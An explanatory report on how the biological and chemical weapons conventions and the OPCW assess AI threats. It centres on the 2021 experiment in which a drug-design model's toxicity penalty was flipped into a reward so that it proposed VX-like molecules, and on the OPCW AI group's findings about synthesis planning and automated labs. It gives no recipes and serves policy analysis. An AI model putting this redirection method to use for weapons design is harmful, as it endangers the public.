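# How biological and chemical weapons treaty meetings assess threats from artificial intelligence

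## What do the two conventions ban, and who meets under them?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban biological and chemical weapons, respectively. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975; the CWC opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Their member governments, called "states parties", meet regularly, mostly in Geneva for the BWC and in The Hague for the CWC. They review how the treaties are working, debate compliance and assess new science. This now includes artificial intelligence (AI), because it can help people design molecules and proteins, plan chemical syntheses and find answers to technical questions.

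The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the CWC. It collects declarations from governments and sends inspectors to check them. The BWC has no equivalent organisation and no verification system. Many of the differences in how members of the two conventions deal with AI result from this.

Nearly every state belongs to both treaties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 BWC states parties in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the BWC without ratifying it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but UN records list Kiribati as the 189th to join, in May 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gives 189 in *The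 Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), so 189 is probably right. The CWC had 193 states parties when its yearly conference opened in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

### What the treaties prohibit

Under Article I of the BWC, members agree "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The ban covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce, or synthetic copies of them) whenever their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Article I does not list use among the banned acts, but UNODA reads the treaty as effectively prohibiting it, and the Geneva Protocol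 of 1925 already banned it in war. Other articles forbid members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons and require them to enforce the ban at home.

Article I of the CWC bans the use of chemical weapons outright. It also forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer them, or to make military preparations for using them. Members must not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do any of these things (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I*).

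What counts as a chemical weapon is a matter for Article II, which the OPCW publishes on its website. The definition has three parts, and each part counts as a weapon even when someone stores it separately from the others:

- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients from which people make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and provided that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes";
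- shells, spray tanks and other munitions or devices built specifically to kill or injure by releasing those chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions and devices.

A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The definition does not mention software, so how far the ban covers it is open to argument.

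Both treaties cover a very wide class of substances but exempt legitimate uses. Under what arms control specialists call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or biological agent is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. A town's waterworks keeps chlorine to disinfect drinking water. This chlorine is not a weapon, because the purpose is peaceful, the chemical is suitable for it, and the stock roughly matches the volume of water that the plant treats. If an armed group takes the same cylinders to gas a village, they become chemical weapons under the treaty even before they are used, because the purpose has changed. If the waterworks held a hundred times more chlorine than it could ever use, the quantity would no longer fit the purpose, and other governments would have grounds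 to ask questions even if its managers said the chlorine was for clean water. Intent is hard to see from outside, but an inspector can check the type and quantity of a chemical.

After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, people kept asking whether chlorine is a chemical weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the arms control website The Trench, answered that it is one whenever someone releases it deliberately to harm or kill. The article explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits certain purposes for toxic chemicals, not the chemicals themselves.

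Readers new to the CWC often take its three lists of chemicals, the Schedules, for the ban itself. The Schedules serve verification. They tell governments which chemicals to declare and tell the OPCW where to concentrate its inspections. The criteria for Schedule 3 in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) include whether anyone has produced, stockpiled or used a chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, how much it matters for making chemicals on the other lists, and whether industry may produce it in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Chlorine is on none of the three lists, and yet an attacker's chlorine is a chemical weapon. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* puts the rule, any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes counts, whether or not it appears in a Schedule. (Inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, so the lists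 are not quite the whole of verification either.)

This gap between the ban and the lists matters for AI. If a program proposes a poison that nobody has made before, the poison will probably not be on any Schedule. Making it as a weapon would still break the treaty, but declarations and inspections built around known chemicals could easily miss it.

The BWC has no Schedules, so it relies entirely on the general purpose criterion. SIPRI's *Science Technology Impacts Biological Toxin Weapons Convention* describes the criterion as how the treaty covers new discoveries and future "novel" agents. In 2016, BWC members reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant developments "in the life sciences and in other fields of science", according to UNODA's *Science and technology*. Both treaties cover toxins. Ricin, which comes from castor beans, is a biological agent under the BWC and a Schedule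 1 chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Who meets, and how they decide

The CWC's main bodies are set up in the treaty itself, as shown in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VIII*. The BWC's meetings are based largely on later decisions by its members. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, describes the current arrangement.

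| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CWC Conference of the States Parties | All members, every year | Oversees the treaty, adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council |
| CWC Executive Council | 41 members, elected for two years | Supervises the work between conferences and takes up doubts about compliance |
| CWC Review Conference | All members, about every five years | Examines how the treaty works, including the effect of new science |
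| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 experts, in a personal capacity | Advises on science; decides nothing |
| BWC Meeting of States Parties | All members, three days a year | Manages the programme of work between Review Conferences |
| BWC Review Conference | All members, about every five years | Reviews the treaty and decides on further action |
| BWC Working Group | Open to all members, 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 | Negotiates proposals for strengthening the treaty |
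| BWC Implementation Support Unit | Four staff in Geneva | Organises meetings and collects members' annual reports |

The next BWC Review Conference is due by 2027. The CWC's follows in 2028, according to the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Governments do most of the speaking in official sessions. At the CWC Conference, each member has one representative, with advisers, and one vote. BWC members prepare their positions in regional groups: a Western Group, an Eastern European Group, and a group of non-aligned and other states. In 2022 Russia left the Eastern European Group and declared itself a "Group of One". States outside a treaty can attend but cannot take part in decisions. Israel and Djibouti, for example, attended the 2022 BWC Review Conference, though neither is a BWC member. Non-governmental organisations can register, follow the public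 sessions and usually make short statements in a slot that the chair sets aside.

The two treaties differ most in what happens when members disagree. Under the CWC, the Conference should settle matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If it cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the sides together, after which a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. In the Executive Council, decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 of the 41. A minority can therefore be outvoted, as Syria was when it lost its voting rights at the OPCW in 2021. Under a strict consensus rule, Syria could have blocked that decision itself. The Council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *OPCW Has Restored Syria's Rights in the Organisation* (2026).

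The BWC Working Group has no such fallback and must adopt its report by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. Richard Guthrie explains in his daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), that delegations rarely get all they want under this rule but can agree as long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses.

His account of the August 2026 session shows how this works in practice. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, worked from a colour-coded draft. Green marked text that delegations had agreed in formal session, yellow marked text they had agreed only in informal talks, and the rest was still open. On the first morning the chair tried to turn yellow text green, which normally goes smoothly, but a delegation objected to the first paragraph. More objections followed, some from delegations that had accepted the same words informally.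 By the next day 90.6 per cent of the text was green, but the agreement was provisional, so if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. One holdout can also keep a passage open. When delegations tried to settle disputed wording on how to choose scientific experts, only the United States did not join.

After that session the group had one more week scheduled, 7 to 11 December 2026. Past experience is not encouraging, since an earlier negotiation on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001.

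A remark about AI at these meetings can carry very different weight depending on where it is made. A decision of the Conference, or a final document adopted by a Review Conference, expresses what the members have agreed. A government's statement in an official session goes on the record, but it gives only that government's position and does not commit the other members. In November 2026, for example, the United Kingdom named AI among the pressures on the ban in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published.

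Side events, which have even less standing, are talks and panels that governments, institutes or campaign groups hold alongside an official session, often in the same building and before some of the same diplomats. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's support unit jointly ran two during the August 2026 session, where speakers covered the design of scientific advisory bodies and a scale for rating the risks of AI protein-design tools (UNIDIR, 2026). Nothing said at a side event enters the negotiated text unless a delegation raises it in the official session. Raed al-Saleh used to speak for victims of chemical attacks at side events of the OPCW conference, on behalf of the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Praises Damascus's Role* that he addressed the conference itself in November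 2026, as a Syrian minister leading a state delegation.

Expert conferences outside the treaties have no formal standing. An important one here is Spiez CONVERGENCE, a series that Switzerland started in 2014 to examine how advances in chemistry and biology affect the two conventions. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs it with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe how the organisers choose topics and speakers for their possible effect on the treaties and bring scientists and company researchers together with government officials. Participants can discuss awkward subjects without having to negotiate a text, but the meetings cannot oblige any government to act.

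### The duty to review science

Both treaties require their members to keep up with science. Article XII of the BWC, which UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes in full, called for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was working. That review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article required only one such conference, and members agreed to hold each later one.

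Article VIII of the CWC attaches a similar duty to the five-yearly Review Conferences, and it also requires the Conference of the States Parties to "review scientific and technological developments that could affect the operation of this Convention". For that purpose, the Conference must direct the OPCW's Director-General to establish a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The Director-General appoints its members in consultation with governments and may also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects, so a group on AI could be set up without a new treaty or negotiation. The board's published terms of reference include advising the Review Conference and reporting on emerging technologies that could help with verification.

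The CWC has a standing scientific board because its text requires one, and because there is an organisation with a budget and a head to run it. The BWC has neither such a clause nor such an organisation. Its support unit dates only from 2006, and its four staff, who also organise the meetings and handle members' annual reports, can hardly do the work of a scientific board. Governments have put forward many proposals for a regular science review, but as Brackmann and colleagues noted in 2022, none had won consensus. Later that year the Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it and left the design to the BWC Working Group, whose *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that wording.

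### The AI tools under discussion

"AI" in these meetings can mean several different things. The most familiar is the chatbot, which answers questions in ordinary prose using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The worry is that a chatbot could explain or troubleshoot technical work for someone who lacks the training.

Generative models for molecules and proteins propose new structures that they predict will meet a user's goal, such as binding to a particular target in the body. Drug companies use them to look for medicines. These models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, because people can use a program that predicts toxicity to search for more toxic molecules as well as to avoid them.

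Once someone has chosen a molecule, a retrosynthesis tool suggests how to make it by working backwards to possible starting materials and steps. Chemists did this by hand long before they had software for it, and a suggested route may still fail in the lab.

In a cloud laboratory, automated equipment carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet and never handle the materials. The laboratory doesn't have to use AI, but a chatbot or other program could write the instructions. It is the only one of these tools that handles physical materials. The others produce text, structures or plans, and someone must still obtain the ingredients, make the agent and find a way to deliver it.

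## What did the Swiss conference experiment on AI-designed poisons show?

In September 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that uses AI to look for medicines, told a conference in Switzerland that it had used its own software to look for poisons instead. In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known. Researchers were still citing the case in late 2026. It is good evidence that people can easily redirect a drug-design tool, but since nobody made or tested any of the molecules, it is only weak evidence that they would end up with a weapon.

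### Why a drug company was talking about poisons

The conference was Spiez CONVERGENCE. According to Spiez Laboratory's *Annual Report 2024*, Switzerland launched it on the recommendation of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board because chemistry and biology were converging. Chemists were synthesising biological molecules, and manufacturers were using enzymes, which come from living things, to make chemicals. This blurred the line between the subjects of the two conventions.

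Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* web page lists conferences in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2022, each of which led to a report. A sixth followed in August and September 2024, with 76 invited experts from 13 countries and four international organisations. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support the series.

The organisers search the recent scientific literature for topics and also return to old ones. This matters for judging the 2021 case, because first impressions at Spiez have sometimes been wrong in both directions. In 2016 participants heard about basic research on folding DNA into tiny three-dimensional structures. Its relevance to weapons was unclear, but by 2018 other researchers were using such structures to carry drugs and toxic molecules to chosen targets, and arms control specialists began to take more interest. 3D printing, by contrast, first raised fears that people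 could make weapons equipment at home and so get around export controls. In 2022 Brackmann and colleagues, who work for the two institutes behind the conference, wrote that the technology had not developed as feared.

Speakers at Spiez are mostly scientists and company researchers who have never worked on weapons. The organisers ask them, "What harm could your research do?" Many have not thought about this before, because they approach their projects with a useful result in mind. Some begin to think about it when they receive the invitation.

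Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the Swiss conference's organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to prepare a talk on the dual-use risks of AI in drug discovery. The company's researchers started with a thought experiment about how someone might misuse their tools, then decided to carry it out.

### How the experiment worked

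In a drug-design program of this kind, one part proposes molecules and another predicts their properties and scores them. The scores guide the next round of proposals. When the goal is a medicine, a molecule gains points for its predicted effect on the disease and loses points for predicted toxicity.

In an invented example, one candidate molecule earns eight points for its effect and loses six for toxicity, while another earns seven and loses one. The second wins by six points to two, and the program looks for more molecules like it. The company's researchers turned the toxicity penalty into a reward. With the same points, the first candidate would then win by fourteen to eight, and the program would move towards poisons.

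The team adapted algorithms it had already developed for finding medicines, and it used publicly available data. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, who worked on the experiment, said it "felt a little surreal" because the output looked so much like the company's ordinary commercial work.

Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the case in March 2022 as a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons policy at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control specialist at Spiez Laboratory. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the commentary as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to search for new compounds.

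Some accounts overstated the experiment's scope. Tech Brew ran a headline about chemical weapons, but told readers in the article that people could easily turn drug-discovery algorithms to making bioweapons. VX is a synthetic chemical, not a microbe or a toxin, so it falls under the CWC rather than the BWC. The experiment produced no evidence about whether AI can help anyone design or alter a virus, which is a different problem that requires different tools.

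### What the 40,000 molecules were

The program proposed 40,000 structures and itself judged them toxic. That number, the most quoted from the experiment, measures how quickly the software can list candidates and is easily misread as a count of poisons. Brackmann and colleagues report that thousands of the structures resembled VX and that the software predicted these would be even more toxic than VX.

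A good predictor can still produce a list made up mostly of mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a program examines a million molecules, of which 1,000 are extremely toxic. The predictor recognises 90 per cent of these, or 900, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only about one in twelve of the 10,890 molecules on the final list would be extremely toxic.

Searching for the highest scores can make prediction errors more common among the results, since a molecule may have an extreme score because it is extremely toxic or because the predictor is badly wrong about it. Nobody knows what share of the molecules on the 2021 list were as toxic as predicted, because finding out would have required making and testing suspected nerve agents.

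The presence of VX, a known nerve agent, is the nearest thing to a check on the results, because it shows that at least part of the search reached dangerous molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of computer methods in cancer drug design, reports that the search also produced other known chemical warfare agents. This makes it more plausible that some of the unfamiliar structures would be toxic too, but it doesn't show which ones, and a small difference between two molecules can greatly change their effects in the body.

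Rediscovering VX would not help an attacker, because chemists have known about it for decades. The new structures might help, but a very toxic molecule can still be too hard to make, or too unstable to store and spread. The experiment did not address these problems.

The experiment also had no comparison group. Measuring uplift (how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI tool than with the resources they would otherwise have) would have required comparing the company's result with what a chemist could achieve without the program. The company was preparing a conference talk and didn't attempt this comparison. Later red-team exercises have tried to measure uplift directly, with varying success.

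The company's experiment showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design system and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular candidate was toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes this sensible distinction and argues that the dual-use danger lies in the redirection, whether or not those particular structures are toxic.

The size of the danger depends on how accurate the predictions are. If a large share of the candidates were as toxic as predicted, the tool would save a weapons programme a good deal of work, but a person who redirected it would mostly waste time and money in the laboratory if nearly all of them were harmless. The 2021 experiment can't show which is the case.

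### Marc-Michael Blum's objection

Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist who once headed the OPCW's laboratory, replied in the same journal in 2022 with a letter titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". One of his objections was that a person who wants a chemical weapon would find it easier to copy an old one than to work out how to make a new one. Chemists already know how to make the traditional chemical warfare agents, and some of the methods are in print.

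This objection is strong because it holds even if the software's predictions are perfect. Someone planning an attack needs a molecule that they can make and that will work, even if it isn't the most toxic one possible. A known agent is more likely to meet both requirements, so most attackers don't need an AI tool that offers thousands of untried alternatives.

Brackmann and colleagues reason similarly about viruses. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Switzerland reconstructed the virus within 33 days of its genetic sequence being published. This showed that the step from data to physical material, which the poison experiment never took, is possible in biology. Yet Brackmann and colleagues thought misuse would become a concern only if rebuilding a pathogen became easier than obtaining a natural sample, or if the attacker wanted an altered version.

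The second of those cases shows where Blum's objection is weaker. Some people might prefer a new poison to an old, well-documented one. A government hiding a weapons programme might want a substance that inspectors would not know to look for, and an assassin might want one that hospitals and police laboratories would be slow to identify.

But a government like that would probably have experienced chemists, who could look for new agents without AI. The tool might save them time, but it would not give them an ability they lacked. AI could make the greatest difference to someone with little training, but that person also has the most reason to follow Blum's advice and choose a known agent, or to steal some chlorine. Novel molecules therefore seem a more serious worry for inspectors watching states than for police watching small groups.

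The treaty also covers new poisons, because its ban extends beyond the chemicals listed in its Schedules. Whether running such a search on a computer could itself break the ban is a separate legal question.

### The authors' answer

Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins replied to Blum in the same journal with a short letter, "A teachable moment for dual-use". As the title suggests, they cared most about how scientists think about their own work. In a later article they compared their experience with that of other scientists who had built powerful technologies without understanding how people might misuse them. They hoped the experiment would get the attention of people who use generative AI.

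Blum and the paper were partly addressing different questions. Blum asked whether an attacker would gain much from the software. The paper was about whether the people who build and use such software had noticed that it could design poisons, and the company that ran the experiment evidently had not until a conference organiser asked. Both can be right, because a tool may be of little use to today's attackers while its makers are still careless about it.

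Brackmann and colleagues side with both, calling the case a wake-up call that people should see in a wider context. They are not neutral, since Invernizzi, one of their article's four authors, also signed the commentary and the reply to Blum. Still, they take Blum's objection seriously. They conclude from running the conference that researchers' lack of awareness is often a bigger problem than their intentions. They complain that universities often neglect to teach responsible science, and recommend existing codes such as The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists.

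Teaching is a limited defence. It may persuade well-meaning researchers to be careful about what they publish and whom they supply, but it does nothing to stop someone who already means harm. It may even tell that person where to look, a risk the authors had to weigh when they decided to publish.

### What has changed since 2021

Blum put "yet" in his title, and the tools have improved since. In 2021 the company's program proposed molecules and went no further. At the sixth Spiez conference, in 2024, participants discussed software that also suggests how to make a chemical. They heard about language models that predict chemical reactions, and about one AI agent that can plan a synthesis and control the equipment that carries it out. (An agent in this sense is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using other software or machines as it goes.)

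They also discussed "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the result goes back to the AI. Drug companies can use these laboratories to narrow a long list of predicted molecules to a short list of tested ones with much less human labour. In principle, the same arrangement could sort a list of predicted poisons, which nobody did in 2021.

The conference nonetheless reached cautious conclusions. Spiez Laboratory reported that AI can search huge numbers of molecules efficiently, but that the results still need to be confirmed by laboratory experiments, which machines increasingly perform. Misusing the new methods would take further testing and development, and usually only states have the resources for that.

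That last conclusion largely supports Blum, but it is a judgement that a group of well-informed people reached in 2024, not a measurement. The word "usually" also allows for exceptions, which nobody has described.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* confirms that the basic point about redirection still holds for current methods. The clearest change has been in access. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a July 2026 paper on the misuse of predictive chemistry, says that anyone with a computer and a basic knowledge of coding can now use machine learning in chemistry. It adds that language models can answer graduate-level science questions and can do harder tasks when they run as agents. It also argues that chemistry has received too little attention compared with biology and advanced AI.

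In 2021 the experiment required specialists with their own software. By 2026 the computer work had become easier for almost everyone, and far more people could attempt something similar, which strengthens the company's warning. It does not follow that more people could make a nerve agent, because there is much less evidence that the laboratory work has become easier for untrained people. Automated laboratories still need ingredients, and their owners and suppliers might notice a strange request.

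Blum's argument therefore still holds up well for attackers who want something that works. It is now somewhat weaker for those who want a new substance, because he relied on the difficulty of finding a way to make one, and software can now help with that. How much it helps is uncertain, because an untrained person may be unable to tell why a suggested method failed.

### How the authors handled the risk of publishing

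The authors left operational details out of their commentary. Ekins explains in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the company had not licensed the software to anyone. It ran the software itself on clients' projects, under close control, and chose carefully whom it worked with, mainly large pharmaceutical, chemical and consumer goods companies. He writes that the results had alarmed the authors as much as anyone, and that interviewers, scientists and the public kept asking questions.

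These precautions protected only one company's program. The idea was simple enough to state in a sentence and soon appeared in newspapers, and the data the work relied on remained public. The researchers also relaxed their caution a little later on, when they shared more details of the experiment. Anyone with similar software could probably have guessed the main step without reading about it, so publishing likely did little harm. The benefit was that drug companies heard about the problem from people in their own industry.

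If keeping one program private does little, a stronger measure would have to deal with the data such programs learn from. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, as its title suggests, takes up this approach. But researchers have already copied much of the public data, and nobody can recall those copies. Drug companies also need toxicity data to avoid harming patients. Ekins says his company wants to understand how chemicals such as pesticides and nerve agents break down, and that this knowledge could also be useful for protection.

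### Where the case went next

Officials first heard about the experiment at the conference itself, which people who work on chemical and biological arms control attended alongside the researchers. A year later, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the 2022 conference and then visited Spiez Laboratory. In March 2025, two of the organisers, Sophie Reiners of ETH Zurich and Max Brackmann of Spiez Laboratory, presented the series at a side event during a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council, chaired by the Swiss ambassador. The OPCW therefore had close contact with the conference while concern about AI was growing, but this does not prove that the experiment caused any particular OPCW decision.

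In its annual report for 2024, Spiez Laboratory looked back on ten years of the conference and highlighted gene editing, the convergence of biology and chemistry with computing, and folded DNA. The passage on computing covers AI and automated laboratories but does not mention the 2021 experiment. By then the organisers' interest had shifted from one alarming list of molecules to the whole process from design to production.

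The stated purpose of the series has widened too. The older web page described it as a place to discuss "chemistry making biology and biology making chemistry". Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), published in March of that year, describes the focus as the convergence of "various disciplines" and now lists export controls alongside the two conventions. Governments use these controls to decide who may buy sensitive chemicals and equipment, so they affect the physical steps that the 2021 experiment left out. The seventh conference would fall in 2026 on the usual two-year schedule, but the page gives no date for it.

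## What has the chemical weapons organisation concluded about AI?

The OPCW's fullest assessment is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 120-page report that its AI group published in March. The group concluded that AI tools make it easier to plan how to produce a toxic chemical, and that automated laboratories may reduce the need for practical skill. It also expected signs of misuse to show up more often in computer records and less reliably in purchases of chemicals and equipment. The group relied on published research and expert briefings and ran no experiments of its own. Much of its advice is about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work.

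These are the conclusions of advisers, not of the organisation's members. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slide presentation of the report, describes the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical and leaves the political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

### How AI reached the OPCW's agenda

The Scientific Advisory Board turned to AI gradually. In its report to the 2013 Review Conference, completed in 2012, it noted that chemical databases were growing and that people were sharing more data worldwide. Participants discussed uses of AI at a workshop the board held in Brazil in 2017, and the board's 2018 report included a section on big data, informatics and AI. A two-day workshop in June 2022 covered drug discovery, automation and the planning of chemical syntheses. The board then told the 2023 Review Conference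 that the OPCW should monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely and consider its opportunities as well as its risks.

In April 2024 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, invited ten outside experts to The Hague for two days. They came from universities and from companies including IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group concerned with AI risks. In May the board heard briefings on machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024) and recommended setting up a working group. Arias gave the keynote speech at a German government conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin on 28 June and announced the new group in July.

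In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a three-day Global Conference on AI and the treaty in Rabat. The 190 participants came from 46 member states, about a quarter of the membership, and from all five OPCW regional groups. The conference's full title put the benefits first, referring to AI's role in "advancing the implementation" of the treaty. According to a later OPCW paper (2025), participants also discussed risks but stressed that every region should have access to the benefits and that AI could help developing countries carry out their treaty duties.

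Campaigners wanted more attention to the dangers. In *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation*, a statement to the OPCW's yearly conference a month after the Rabat meeting, Roul and Kiyaei (2024) called for proactive measures against AI-driven threats. They too accepted that AI could improve verification.

### How the AI group worked

The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 member states and included three members of the Scientific Advisory Board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco as her deputy. Most of the others were university chemists, but the group also had people from Google DeepMind, the software company Chemical.AI and the Austrian army's defence centre for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

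Arias asked the group to review the state of the art, and likely progress in the near term, in six areas:

- predicting how to synthesise a chemical;
- automated and remote production;
- the quality and protection of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and generating data about them;
- combining readings from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

For each area, he asked what people could now do that had been impossible before, and which obstacles would remain. He also asked which warning signs might reveal misuse, which AI tools were ready for the OPCW to use, and which existing rules could help prevent misuse. The work included no experiments because these terms called for a review of current technology.

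After an online introduction in January, the full group met three times. The first meeting was in The Hague from 9 to 11 April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The second was in Shanghai in June, at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS countries, a grouping of emerging economies (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). The group returned to the Netherlands in September. Members also held video meetings every two weeks from March to November. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. These three rarely support the same AI policy work, and their shared support may have made the report easier for a divided membership to accept.

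The group heard three presentations from OPCW staff, ten from its own members and 13 from invited experts. The experts included researchers from IBM and the chip company NVIDIA, and an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and already uses AI to process documents. Four subgroups divided the six areas among themselves, and the whole group then agreed on every finding and recommendation by consensus.

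A panel like this is well placed to judge what the tools can do, but some members worked for companies that make them. Its main example of what AI prediction can achieve is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. There is no sign that these ties distorted the findings. The panel's makeup does mean that members knew more about building and using AI than about how someone would use it to make a weapon, although a few came from military institutions.

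The group also used AI to write its report. Members fed drafts and notes into Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which merged them into a continuous text for the experts to check. In an annex, the group claimed that people and AI together had done better work than either could have done alone, but it did not describe any comparison to support this.

### Planning a synthesis

Making a chemical weapon requires ingredients, equipment and practical knowledge. Chemists learn much of that knowledge at the bench and seldom write it down. It includes knowing why a reaction has failed, how to adjust it and what changes in a larger batch. The group found that AI tools can now do part of a chemist's work by suggesting a route to a molecule, the substances needed and the reaction conditions. It concluded that the tools make a synthesis technically easier to plan and shorten the search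 for a workable route.

The evidence for this finding is mainly reviews and software papers about ordinary chemistry, such as *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthesis Prediction* by Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2023). These papers give good reason to think that trained chemists can plan faster with AI, but weaker reason to think that an untrained person could produce a nerve agent, because the group cited no trial that measured how much AI improves people's performance.

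In another chapter, on predicting the properties of molecules, the group went further and wrote that people with little formal training in chemistry could increasingly use public tools to pick out toxic molecules. The only source it cited in that passage is the commentary on the 2021 Spiez experiment. Specialists carried out that experiment with their own software, so it can't show what a beginner would achieve.

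The same chapter does help with a question the Spiez experiment left open, which is how far to trust a computer's prediction that a molecule is toxic. The group cited Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018), whose model averaged 87 per cent "balanced accuracy" across nine standard toxicity tests covering 190,000 chemicals. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful chemicals and the share of harmless ones that the model identifies correctly.) When laboratories repeated the animal tests, the results agreed 81 per cent of the time on average.

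So prediction can work well for chemicals in general. But an average over nine tests is weak evidence of how well it works for extremely poisonous molecules unlike any in the training data, which are the ones that matter here. The group noted that little public information exists even about the nerve agents that members added to Schedule 1 in 2020. A model therefore has less data to learn from about such chemicals.

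### Automated laboratories and practical skill

Automated laboratories might do some of the physical work that AI planning tools leave undone. The group considered cloud laboratories, which carry out customers' orders remotely, and self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments.

Cloud laboratories already operate, mostly serving drug development, biotechnology and materials research. *Documenting Cloud Labs* (2025), by Lee, Persaud and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, identified 15 organisations running them. The group relied on this paper and a SIPRI paper about export controls, both of which discuss possible misuse. The group itself concluded that a customer could "in principle" combine a planning tool with a remote laboratory and obtain a complex molecule without touching the ingredients or operating any equipment.

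Governments watching for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity, because the customer would have bought only a service. But the arrangement also adds a company that can check the customer, examine the order and refuse it, an obstacle that a chemist working alone in a rented building doesn't face. Whether cloud laboratories make misuse easier therefore depends a good deal on how carefully their owners check orders, and the group offered no measurements of that.

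The organisation was cautious about self-driving laboratories, which are still most common in advanced research. One of its sources, a review by Tobias and Wahab (2025), judged that the safety and security concerns appear manageable if people plan ahead, keep humans accountable and protect the systems against hackers. The review also found the laboratories' long-term future hard to predict, because the cost and ownership of the technology could slow their progress.

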